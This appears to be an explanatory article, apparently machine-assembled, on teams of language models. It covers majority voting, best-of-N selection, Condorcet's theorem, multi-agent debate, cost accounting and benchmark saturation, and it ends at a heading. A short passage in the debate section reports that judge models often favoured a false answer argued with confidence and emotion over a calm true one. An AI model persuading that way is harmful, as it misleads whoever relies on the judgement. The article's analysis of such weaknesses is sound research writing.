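# Teams of language models: how frameworks coordinate them, and how accuracy changes with the number of agents

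## What it means to put several language models on one problem

A multi-agent language model system gives one question or task to several language models, or to several copies of the same model, and combines their outputs into a single result. The models may work independently, read one another's drafts, or take separate parts of the task. Designers hope that the combined answer will be right more often than a single model's answer. Whether the gain is real, and worth the extra computation, depends a good deal on what the team is compared with.

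The idea of building intelligence out of many parts is older than language models. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, argued in his 1980s book *The Society of Mind* that a mind consists of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) drew on the book in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* and called their method a "society of minds". Unlike Minsky's processes, each member of their society was a full copy of the model behind ChatGPT and could attempt the whole question alone. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered built-in multi-agent support, according to *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), a study by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. These products work more like a manager with staff than a debate. A lead model starts other models, gives each a part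 of the task and assembles the results.

### How one model answers a question

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a sampling procedure draws one of them. A setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens are drawn. If the model's raw score for token i is zᵢ, the sampler uses probabilities proportional to exp(zᵢ / T), where T is the temperature. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have probabilities of about 88% and 12% at T = 0.7, and the first token's probability approaches 100% as T approaches zero.

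At a temperature above zero, two runs on the same question can differ at a single token and then reach different answers, because each new token depends on the ones before it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a temperature of zero when their model made one attempt at a problem and 0.7 when it made a hundred, because those values gave the best results. A team of identical copies with identical prompts depends on this randomness, since without it every copy would give the same answer.

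What the model writes before its answer also matters. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user gets the model to write out intermediate steps first. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight worked examples in front of each question. In one illustration, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when it replied directly and 9, the correct answer, when it wrote the steps. On a test of school word problems, the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Accuracy stayed at about the baseline when a model printed a row of dots in place of the steps, or wrote the steps after the answer. The benefit therefore seems to come from the content and position of the steps, not from extra output alone. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think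 step by step" is enough to make a model write out steps without worked examples.

Developers later built the habit into the models. A reasoning model produces a long stretch of intermediate text, measured in thinking tokens, before it answers, and the user can often choose how much effort it spends. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is an early example. Its developers trained it by comparing groups of its own outputs against fixed rules (Stanford HAI, *AI Index Report 2026*, 2026). More thinking can improve results considerably. When Vals AI had OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol build web applications, they passed 77.6% of interface tests at medium effort and 89% at maximum. A team of GPT 6 Sol agents at medium effort reached 84.9%. But *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) warns that longer reasoning can also add redundant steps and compound early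 errors. In the Vals AI test, Claude Opus 5.5 did not improve significantly at the higher setting.

### One word problem, three arrangements

An *agent* here is one language model instance with its own prompt and its own context, which is the text the model has to work from. Two agents can therefore run on the same underlying model. A team is *homogeneous* if its agents have the same model, prompt and tools, and *mixed* if they differ in any of these. A *call* is one request to a model, and a *round* is one pass in which every active agent produces or revises an answer. The *topology* is the pattern of who receives whose messages, which one can draw as a graph with agents as points and messages as arrows. *Aggregation* is the last step, in which a rule or another model turns many answers into one.

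Du and colleagues use a problem that shows the differences well. A treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems are there? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the answer is 595.

The first arrangement is separate answers followed by a vote. Three agents answer the same question in one round without seeing one another's work, so the graph has three points and no arrows. If two agents write 595 and the third writes 225, the vote returns 595 without correcting the third agent's mistake. If they write 595, 225 and 560, the vote is tied and a tie-breaking rule determines the result.

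Agents can also read one another's solutions. Du and colleagues print a transcript of two agents doing this on the same problem. In the first round, one agent subtracted the 35 in the wrong place, guessed the number of rubies and arrived at 225, while the other got 595. In the second round, each received the other's working. The first agent adopted 140 rubies but still subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. Both answered 595 in the third round. A third agent would give each of the others one more solution to read, and every point in the graph would have an arrow to every other. The exchange used the working behind the answers, which a vote discards. Mistakes can also spread this way, since an agent with the right answer can adopt a wrong one, and Du and colleagues saw debates settle confidently on incorrect answers.

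In a planner-worker arrangement, the planner assigns the ruby count to one worker and the emerald count to another, then adds their results to the number of diamonds. The workers exchange messages only with the planner. This takes four calls, with one to plan, one for each worker and one to combine the results. Here the second worker can't start until the first has finished, unless the planner gives it the full expression 2 × (175 − 35), so dividing the work saves no time. More importantly, no two agents answer the same question. If the first worker returns 130 rubies, the second doubles that to 260 and the planner returns a total of 565, with no competing answer to cast doubt on it. The planner can order a check, but that adds more work. This arrangement suits a large job with separable parts, such as a web application with a database and an interface, better than a sum with three terms.

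### Why three agents can cost nine calls

Descriptions of a team usually give the number of agents, N, but the cost of running it depends on the number of calls. When every agent answers in every one of R rounds, the team makes N × R calls. Three agents and three rounds take nine calls, three for the first answers and three for each of the two revisions. A fair baseline for this team is therefore a vote over nine independent answers, since a vote over three would use only a third as many calls.

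Two systems that make the same number of calls can use different numbers of tokens, because agents that read one another's answers need longer inputs. For example, if the question takes 60 tokens, every answer takes 200, and each agent keeps the whole exchange in its context, then an agent's input starts at 60 tokens and grows by 200 with each answer.

| | Input per call, round 1 | Input per call, round 2 | Input per call, round 3 | Total input | Total output |
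|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, three rounds | 60 | 660 | 1,260 | 5,940 | 1,800 |
| Nine independent answers | 60 | none | none | 540 | 1,800 |

The team processes eleven times as much input for the same amount of output. The launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a September 2026 model, gives standard prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those rates, the team costs about 15 cents and the nine separate answers cost 9.5 cents, before any discount for text that the provider has already processed. Vals AI also found that most of the extra cost of its teams came from context that the system sent again with every call.

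The ranking changes again when methods are compared by time, because nine independent calls can run at once, while three rounds must run in sequence. A comparison that gives a team and its alternative equal resources must therefore state whether it equalizes calls, tokens or seconds.

### What a team has to beat

The weakest baseline is one call to one model. Almost any sensible use of extra computation could beat it, so a team of agents that does so provides only weak evidence that cooperation caused the improvement.

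One call with longer thinking is a harder baseline for a team to beat. It needs no second agent or messages, and with current reasoning models it may require only a change of setting. Early papers on agent teams couldn't include this baseline in its present form because their models had no such setting. Du and colleagues did include the closest alternative available, reflection, in which a single model criticises and rewrites its own answer.

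Self-consistency samples several independent answers from one model and returns the most common. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, took 40 samples per question and raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% on the same school word problems. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. The method requires no training, but it needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or letters, rather than essays, which rarely match word for word.

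In best-of-N with a selector, a model samples N answers and a selector picks one. Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct, then sampled 100 solutions per problem and returned the one with the highest score. With enough training data, this helped about as much as a thirtyfold increase in model size. For programming tasks, the selector can be a set of tests that the code must pass. The method's accuracy cannot exceed its coverage, also called pass@N, which is the share of questions for which at least one of the N answers is right. A perfect selector would reach that limit because it would find even a single correct answer among a hundred, whereas a vote would miss it.

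This order from weak to strong is rough. Best-of-N belongs at the top only when its selector is good, and with a poor selector it can do worse than a plain vote. People also combine the methods. *LLM Post-Training* (2025) mentions taking the most common answer and then running a verifier on it. Chen and colleagues group chain-of-thought, self-consistency and best-of-N together as ways to add reasoning steps. They treat exchanges between agents as a separate dimension, reasoning rounds, which has its own failures, such as premature consensus. That division is useful here because a team whose members communicate should beat the methods without communication before we credit communication for its accuracy.

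The measured gain from using several agents depends heavily on the baseline. On 100 school word problems, Du and colleagues measured 77% for one agent, 75% for one agent with reflection, 81% for a majority vote and 85% for debate. Debate gained eight points over one agent but only four over the vote. Its three agents also made six calls over two rounds, while a vote among three agents needs only three. With margins of 3.5 and 3.9 points on these two scores, the four-point gap is weak evidence that debate is better than voting.

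### The tests and how much room they leave

Six tests recur in this literature.

- GSM8K contains about 8,500 school word problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. Cobbe and colleagues introduced it, and its test portion has 1,319 problems.
- MATH covers a range from elementary to advanced mathematics, with 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing, as *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024) describes it. Many researchers use a subset of 500.
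- MMLU asks multiple-choice questions of the kind found in exams, across a wide spread of subjects.
- MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with over 12,000 questions and ten options for each.
- GPQA poses graduate-level science questions. On its hardest 198, the Diamond set, experts with PhDs score 65% and skilled non-experts 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*.
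- HumanEval asks for short computer programs and marks them by running the code.

Current models have little room left to improve on these tests. Stanford HAI reports that leading systems match or exceed human performance on MMLU. On MMLU-Pro, the best model had reached 91.2% by early 2026, and the fifteenth best was only about four points behind. By September 2026, OpenAI's figures for GPQA Diamond were 96.0% for GPT-6 Astra, 95.3% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 93.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, each at its highest-scoring effort setting. GPQA is the only one of the six tests that OpenAI still reports for GPT-6 Astra.

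The usual word for this condition is saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a test saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level that seems attainable. They name HumanEval as a test that saturated rapidly. They divide the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models' scores by the standard error of that gap to get R, then compute an index, exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when R is small. Of 60 tests, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which means a gap of less than about 0.6 standard errors. The index doesn't distinguish a test that models have mastered from one on which they are all stuck at the same low score, so the 29 tests that fail to separate the leaders aren't necessarily solved.

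The benefit of a team is harder to measure when a single model already answers most questions correctly. The single agent in Du and colleagues' experiment failed on 23 of 100 problems, and a team could in principle have solved all 23. A model that scores 96% on GPQA Diamond fails on only about eight of 198 questions. A team that corrected two of those eight would raise the score by about one percentage point, but running the single model again at a temperature above zero could easily change the score by as much.

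## Independent answers: voting and best-of-N

The simplest team is one whose agents answer separately and then vote. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *More Agents Is All You Need*, tested how much accuracy improves as such a team grows to 40 agents. They named their method Agent Forest after the random forest, an older machine learning method that combines many decision trees. It works as follows:

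1. Send the question to the model N times and keep the outputs s₁, s₂, …, s_N.
2. Compare each output with all the others and add up the similarities: V(sᵢ) = Σ sim(sᵢ, sⱼ), over every j except i.
3. Return the output with the highest total.

The function sim depends on the task. For numbers and multiple-choice letters, it amounts to 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. In the treasure chest problem, answers of 595, 595 and 225 would get totals of 1, 1 and 0, so Agent Forest would return 595. This is an ordinary vote and gives the same result as self-consistency. Two programs rarely match exactly, so for code Li and colleagues used BLEU, a machine translation score that measures how many short word sequences two texts share. The method then returns the program most similar to the others, without running any of them.

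Agent Forest is therefore a modest extension of self-consistency. It doesn't require chain-of-thought prompts, and it can handle outputs that never match exactly. A designer can also replace the single call in step 1 with a longer procedure, such as a debate, and vote over the results of several debates.

### What forty agents added in 2024

The experiments used models from 2023, so the scores are out of date. The table gives the accuracy of one call and of 40 agents, averaged over ten runs. In the chess task, a model has to keep track of the pieces during a game.

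| Model | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 35% → 59% | 3% → 9% | 42% → 51% | 14% → 18% |
| Llama2-70B | 54% → 74% | 5% → 11% | 55% → 60% | 12% → 13% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73% → 85% | 29% → 39% | 59% → 70% | 51% → 55% |

On GSM8K, 40 copies of the smaller Llama model scored 59%, compared with 54% for one call to the larger model. However, 40 copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored slightly below one call to GPT-4, which scored 88%. In both comparisons, the 40 copies used 40 times as many calls as the single model.

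The curves rise steeply and then flatten. Llama2-13B roughly matched the larger model's 54% with 15 agents, so the first 14 extra agents added about 19 points and the next 25 added only about five. Li and colleagues report statistically significant differences between teams of 1, 10, 20, 30 and 40, but their test shows only that at least one size differs from the others, and the jump from 1 to 10 could produce that result on its own. Wang and colleagues had already suggested starting with 5 or 10 samples, because accuracy levelled off quickly in most of their experiments. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same flattening in teams of up to 16 copies and attributes it to correlated answers.

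Li and colleagues also varied the difficulty of an artificial task in which the model had to add up several products of random integers and choose the interval that contained the total. As they made the sums harder by widening the range of the integers, the gain from voting first grew and then shrank, roughly as the mathematics of voting predicts.

### The majority-vote formula and Condorcet's theorem

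Suppose a question has two possible answers, N is odd, and each agent is right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that exactly k agents are right is C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of N. The vote is right when k is more than half of N, so its accuracy is

P_N(p) = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N.

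If three agents answer independently and each is right with probability p, their majority vote is right with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The vote is therefore more accurate than one agent when p = 0.8 (89.6% against 80%) but less accurate when p = 0.4 (35.2% against 40%).

The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. *Jury Theorems*, by Dietrich and Spiekermann, states that if voters are independent and each has the same probability p above 1/2 of being right, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches 1. The limit follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of correct votes in a large group settles near p, which is more than half. When p is below 1/2, the majority's accuracy approaches zero for the same reason.

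Adding two voters at a time shows why the accuracy moves steadily in one direction. Two more votes can change the result only if the existing majority leads by a single vote and both newcomers vote against it. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the resulting change as

P_{N+2} − P_N = C(N, (N + 1)/2) · [p(1 − p)]^((N+1)/2) · (2p − 1).

The sign of this expression depends only on 2p − 1, so extra votes help when p is above 1/2 and hurt when it is below. Liu notes that an even number of votes, with ties broken at random, is exactly as accurate as the odd number just below it. Adding a fourth agent to a team of three therefore uses more compute without improving accuracy.

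If copies of a language model get the same prompt and don't communicate, their answers to any given question are independent, because the sampler draws each one afresh. But p varies between questions and is below 1/2 on some. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe this as a tension between the two assumptions of Condorcet's theorem, independence and competence. On one specific problem, independence is plausible, but the problem's misleading features may make the voters incompetent. Averaged over many problems, voters may well be competent, but their mistakes coincide because the same misleading features affect all of them.

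### Why more votes can lower accuracy

A hypothetical test has two-option questions. Each agent is right with probability 0.8 on half of them and 0.4 on the other half.

| Number of agents | Questions with p = 0.8 | Questions with p = 0.4 | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 29.0% | 62.8% |
| 17 | 99.7% | 19.9% | 59.8% |
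| No limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

As agents are added, accuracy rises on the easier half and falls on the harder half, and total accuracy rises and then falls. Going from one agent to three adds 9.6 points on the easier half and takes away 4.8 on the harder half. Going from five to seven adds about 2.5 points and takes away about 2.8. The gains shrink faster than the losses because 0.8 is further from 1/2 than 0.4 is, so votes on the easier questions settle with fewer agents. With 17 agents, the team is less accurate overall than a single agent.

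Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, observed this rise and fall in practice. They had GPT-3.5 answer multiple-choice questions, including high school physics questions from MMLU, and averaged their results over 1,000 runs. On AVERITEC, a test in which the model judges whether evidence supports a claim, voting accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of calls grew from 2 to 1,000. When they split the questions by whether the model's most likely answer was correct, accuracy rose on the questions where it was and fell on the rest, which is good evidence that the mix of questions causes the pattern. AVERITEC accuracy still rose and then fell when a model discarded answers it judged wrong before the vote, so filtering doesn't necessarily remove the pattern.

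They derive the best number of calls for a two-part test like the one above. If a share α of the questions has p₁ above 1/2 and the rest have p₂ below it, the peak is near

K* = 2 · log[ α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂)) ] / log[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ].

In the example this is 2 · log 3 / log 1.5, or about 5.4, which agrees with the peak at five. As printed, the paper's theorem about the shape of the curve matches the shapes to the wrong conditions, so it would predict a steady rise for this example. The formula for K* is still correct where a peak exists. Accuracy peaks after more than one call if p₁ is further from 1/2 than p₂ is and the first two extra votes help on average.

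Voting only on the questions where it helps would be better still. Agreement among samples could help identify them, but it is a useful sign of a correct answer only when the model's most common answer is usually right. Wang and colleagues found that agreement was strongly correlated with accuracy on GSM8K. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on hard science questions, and on most of these questions a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than one sample. Neither agreement among a few samples nor the model's uncertainty about individual tokens could identify which questions to vote on.

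### When a minority answer wins

With more than two possible answers, the most common answer wins even if it has less than half of the votes. Suppose an agent gives the right answer with probability 0.3 and each of seven wrong answers with probability 0.1. The agent is wrong 70% of the time, yet a large enough team will almost always choose the right answer, because the wrong votes are split among seven answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe List and Goodin's extension of Condorcet's theorem to this case, in which the right answer needs only to be more likely than each individual wrong answer.

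Adding votes can also lower accuracy. On one AVERITEC question, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer with probability 34% and a particular wrong answer with probability 56%, so more votes made the wrong answer more likely to win.

A model's ordinary accuracy therefore doesn't determine how well voting will work. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) illustrates this with a set of responses of which 12 are wrong. Voting is right 20.5% of the time if all 12 give the same wrong answer, and 97.8% of the time if they all differ. These figures match a vote over nine responses drawn from a pool of 20, of which eight are correct. An evaluation that records only whether each response was right would miss this difference. Results from two-option tests also may not apply to school word problems, where wrong answers can vary much more.

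*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) expresses the condition as a vote margin, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. As the number of votes grows, the chance that the vote fails shrinks exponentially if the margin is positive, and the chance that it succeeds shrinks exponentially if the margin is negative. In each of two settings, the right answer appeared at least once but lost the vote on 6.6% of the problems. To recover those answers, a team needs a way to recognize them other than counting votes.

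### Why coverage keeps rising

Best-of-N can succeed even when correct answers are rare. If each sample is right with probability p, at least one of N independent samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 1%, this is about 63% at 100 samples and over 99% at 500.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. On 128 MATH problems, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. They also tried three ways to choose an answer without knowing the solution: a vote, the highest score from a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. The best accuracy from these methods was 40.50% with 100 samples and only 41.41% with 10,000.

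Coverage rises for so long because problems differ greatly in difficulty. With N samples, a model has probably solved most problems on which p is well above 1/N and is only beginning to solve those on which p is near 1/N. Each tenfold increase in N therefore lets the model solve another group of harder problems. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts* that if the values of p follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of unsolved problems falls in proportion to N^(−a). The exponent a is small when many problems have p close to zero, and coverage then rises slowly for a long time. Coverage can't include problems on which p is exactly zero. Brown and colleagues found that the Pythia models, which had probably seen little code in training, solved none of the competitive programming problems in CodeContests, even with 10,000 samples.

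Bay and Yearick give a much lower limit for voting. As the model draws more samples, accuracy approaches the share of problems on which its most common answer is correct. In the mixed test above, that share is 50%, while coverage with seven agents is already 98.6%.

That last figure also shows that coverage can be misleading, since seven random guesses on a two-option question include the right answer 99.2% of the time. Coverage is more meaningful when the answer is hard to guess. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K and judged more than 90% of them valid, so lucky guesses explain little of the coverage there.

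### The selector sets the limit

A selector can fail by rejecting right answers or by accepting wrong ones, and false acceptances matter more as N grows. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a selector by its true positive rate τ, the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and its false positive rate f, the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Suppose a team returns the first answer that the selector accepts. A sample is both correct and accepted with probability pτ, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. With unlimited samples, the returned answer is right with probability

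pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)f).

On a hard problem with p = 1%, a selector that accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones has a limit of only about 15%, because wrong answers are so much more common. If it accepts only 0.1% of wrong answers, the limit rises to about 90%. With no false acceptances, the limit is 100%, and a low τ only means the team needs more samples. A selector that seems accurate on ordinary answers can therefore be almost useless on the hard problems for which people want large N.

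Exact checkers come closest to f = 0. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, so a team can keep sampling until one passes. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express the intended problem.

Unit tests are less reliable, since a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. They can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had supposedly correct solutions that failed the tests. In SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real issues in software projects, 11.3% of problems had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same code. Their best-known result depends on the SWE-bench Lite tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, where an issue counted as solved if any attempt passed the tests that grade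 the benchmark. To reach 56% in practice, a developer would need equally good tests before the fix exists.

Most questions have neither proofs nor tests, so a team has to rely on learned judgement. The kind that takes the least computation is the probability that the model itself assigned to each answer. Wang and colleagues found that choosing the most probable sample helped much less than voting. Weighting the votes by length-adjusted probability didn't improve on equal votes, with PaLM 540B scoring 74.1% on GSM8K with weighting and 74.4% without. The model had assigned similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions.

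Trained selectors can do far better than voting, though not on every task. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares a trained selector with a vote over 32 samples. It uses only questions with at least one right and one wrong sample, so a perfect selector would score 100%. In the Countdown puzzle, the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

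| | Countdown | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Vote, all questions | 75.3% | 75.4% |
| Trained selector, all questions | 96.9% | 76.5% |
| Vote, where most samples are right | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Trained selector, where most samples are right | 99.5% | 92.7% |

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) offers a useful measure for such results, the share of the gap between the vote and coverage that a selector closes:

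(selector accuracy − vote accuracy) / (coverage − vote accuracy).

By this measure, the selector closed about 87% of the gap on Countdown but only 4% on GSM8K. This is probably in part because a Countdown solution is easy to check by arithmetic, while checking a word problem requires understanding it. The table also shows that the selector overruled many correct majorities on GSM8K, which cancelled most of its gains on questions where the right answer was in the minority.

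A model can also judge its own answers, often by comparing them with one another. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) tests this with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The accuracy of two existing methods levelled off with more computation on a set of programming problems, and remained far below coverage on competition mathematics. With 128 candidates per mathematics problem, a newer method, SCORPIO, improved the best selection accuracy by eight points over another recent method. Better ways of using a judge can therefore improve selection even when more computation with the same method doesn't. Asking a judge about the same answer several times has limited benefit because the judgements aren't independent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that a vote among them helps only if it raises acceptances of correct answers by a larger factor than acceptances of wrong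 ones.

Using a different model as the judge may avoid some shared mistakes. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) cites 2025 work in which models from other families verified better the less they resembled the solver. But a stronger judge may also help because it already knows the answer. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) separates the two effects in tests on questions about videos, using controls that include a score based strictly on the candidate answers. Across five verifiers, the weakest gained the most from seeing the candidates, which suggests that the stronger ones were solving more of the questions themselves. Selection still produced real gains, including 7.94 points over self-consistency on one test when the verifier was a different model. To show that selection helped, a team that beats a vote by adding a strong judge should also beat the judge working alone.

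Scores can also supplement a vote. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) examines a selector that scores each response by a geometric property of the model's internal activity and returns the highest-scoring one. The selector did worse as N grew, because more samples meant more chances for a wrong answer to get an extreme score. Weighting votes by the model's confidence worked better, because one overconfident mistake then had to outweigh all the samples that agreed on another answer.

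## Multi-agent debate

A vote can return only an answer that some agent has already given. In multi-agent debate, the agents read one another's solutions and revise their own, so the team may finish with an answer that none of them started with. Most later designs modify the procedure of Du and colleagues:

1. Each agent receives the question and writes a solution without seeing the others' work.
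2. A program pastes the other agents' solutions into each agent's context and asks for an updated answer.
3. The program repeats step 2 for a set number of rounds, each time with the newest solutions.
4. The team returns the answer the agents have converged on, or the most common one if they still disagree.

For school word problems, the request in step 2 tells the agent to use the other solutions "as additional information", restates the problem and asks for a number. It doesn't tell the agent to look for mistakes or defend its answer, so the agents compare answers more than they debate. In the treasure chest problem, the agent with the right total of 595 never argued for it. Its second message only agreed with the solution that gave 595, which was its own.

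Small changes in a prompt's wording affect how easily agents give way. Du and colleagues asked agents either to base their answer on the other agents' opinions or to treat those opinions as "additional advice". With the second wording, the agents took longer to agree but settled on better answers. Du and colleagues also found that their agents tended to go along with one another, and suggested that training on human feedback might be the reason.

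As a team grows, the agents' full solutions no longer fit in the context. For larger teams, Du and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT condense the other agents' solutions into one message, which also improved the results. Arithmetic accuracy rose with more agents and more rounds of debate, but levelled off after four rounds.

### What debate gained in 2023

The main experiments used an early ChatGPT model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, with three agents and two rounds. In the arithmetic task, the model had to calculate the value of an expression with six numbers, such as 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27. In the chess task, the model proposed a move and the chess program Stockfish scored it.

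| | Arithmetic | GSM8K | Chess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 67.0% ± 4.7 | 77.0% ± 4.2 | 91.4 ± 10.6 |
| One agent with reflection | 72.1% ± 4.5 | 75.0% ± 4.3 | 102.1 ± 11.9 |
| Majority vote | 69.0% ± 4.6 | 81.0% ± 3.9 | 102.2 ± 6.2 |
| Debate | 81.8% ± 2.3 | 85.0% ± 3.5 | 122.9 ± 7.6 |

Most of the margins on the accuracy scores are about one standard error for 100 problems. If the errors are independent, debate led the vote by about 2.5 standard errors on arithmetic, a much clearer lead than on GSM8K. The vote used only half as many calls as debate, but on arithmetic it scored just two points higher than one agent, so a few more votes probably wouldn't have added the almost 13 points needed to match debate.

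The way a program extracts the final answers may matter more. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ran five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 300 GSM8K problems and compared two extraction methods. With the method from Du and colleagues, debate scored 75.3% and the vote scored 67.0%. When the prompt required a fixed format for the final answer, debate scored 88.7% and the vote scored 94.0%. An agent that revises its solution gets another chance to write the answer in a form the program recognizes, so debate can raise the score without improving the reasoning. This makes the 2023 gains less convincing, though it doesn't prove that they arose the same way.

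Du and colleagues also tested factual accuracy. Debate raised the score from 66.0% to 73.8% on biographies of computer scientists, from 63.9% to 71.1% on 100 MMLU questions, and from 29.3% to 45.2% on naming a legal chess move. They left out the vote in these tests, saying that individual responses were hard to compare. Biographies are hard to compare, but a vote would have been easy on MMLU, where answers are single letters.

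### Opposed sides, weighted opinions and fewer messages

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, used a format closer to a real debate. An affirmative debater answers the question, then a negative debater, prompted to disagree, gives its own reasons and answer. A judge, also a language model, accepts an answer or calls for another round. After the last permitted round, it must extract an answer from the transcript. The design addresses what they call degeneration of thought, in which a model that is confident in an answer tends to repeat it when it reflects, even if the answer is wrong.

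One of their questions is how many times a circle turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle with three times its radius. The answer is 4, because if the small circle has radius r, its centre travels around a circle of radius 4r. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model answered 3, which is the ratio of the two circumferences, and it kept that answer after reflection. In the debate, the negative side counted the extra turn and the judge chose 4.

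On 200 questions with traps of this sort, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26% to 37%, compared with 29.5% for self-consistency and 27.5% for reflection. Liang and colleagues collected these questions for their tempting wrong answers, so they suit compulsory disagreement unusually well. The first debater is wrong about three times in four, so an opponent who has to contradict it is usually right to disagree. On a test where the first answer is usually right, the same instruction makes the opponent argue for a wrong one.

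Translation experiments by Liang and colleagues suggest that debate works better in moderation. Debaters told to disagree on every point did worse than debaters given a milder instruction, and forcing every debate to run for a fixed number of rounds gave worse translations than letting the judge stop it. Adding a third and fourth debater also lowered quality. When Liang and colleagues read some of the longer debates, they found that agents forgot what others had said.

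When a judge decides a debate, the result depends heavily on one model. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge debates between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. It preferred the GPT-4 debater by 136 to 52 when GPT-4 took the negative side and by 120 to 77 when it took the affirmative. They interpret this as bias towards the judge's own model, but GPT-4 was also the better translator, so the counts don't show whether the judge was biased or simply right. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes clearer evidence of a weakness in judges, from Agarwal and Khanna. When one agent stated a true answer calmly and another stated a false one with confidence and emotion, the judge often chose the false answer.

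ReConcile, by Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal, uses agents based on different models and weights their answers by confidence. According to *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), the agents refine their answers this way until they reach a consensus. In a simple version of this weighting, two agents that answer 225 with confidence 0.4 each would lose to one that answers 595 with confidence 0.9. Weighting by confidence helps only if confident agents are right more often. When Du and colleagues asked their agents how confident they were, the agents reported high confidence in every answer. A better sign of confidence was how hard an agent was to persuade. When all the copies had independently given the same fact, persuading one of them to change it was very difficult.

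Sparse communication reduces the number of solutions each agent reads. Five agents exchange 20 messages per round if they all read one another, but only ten if they are arranged in a ring and read only their two neighbours. Choi and colleagues compared these layouts, and a third in which a central agent combines the others' responses, on seven tests. With two rounds of revision, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 73.8% with full communication, 73.3% in the ring and 65.5% with a central agent. For Llama-3.1-8B, another small open model, the averages were 69.3%, 69.9% and 60.9%. Halving the messages therefore changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point, while routing everything through one agent lowered it by about eight.

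### How a debate should end

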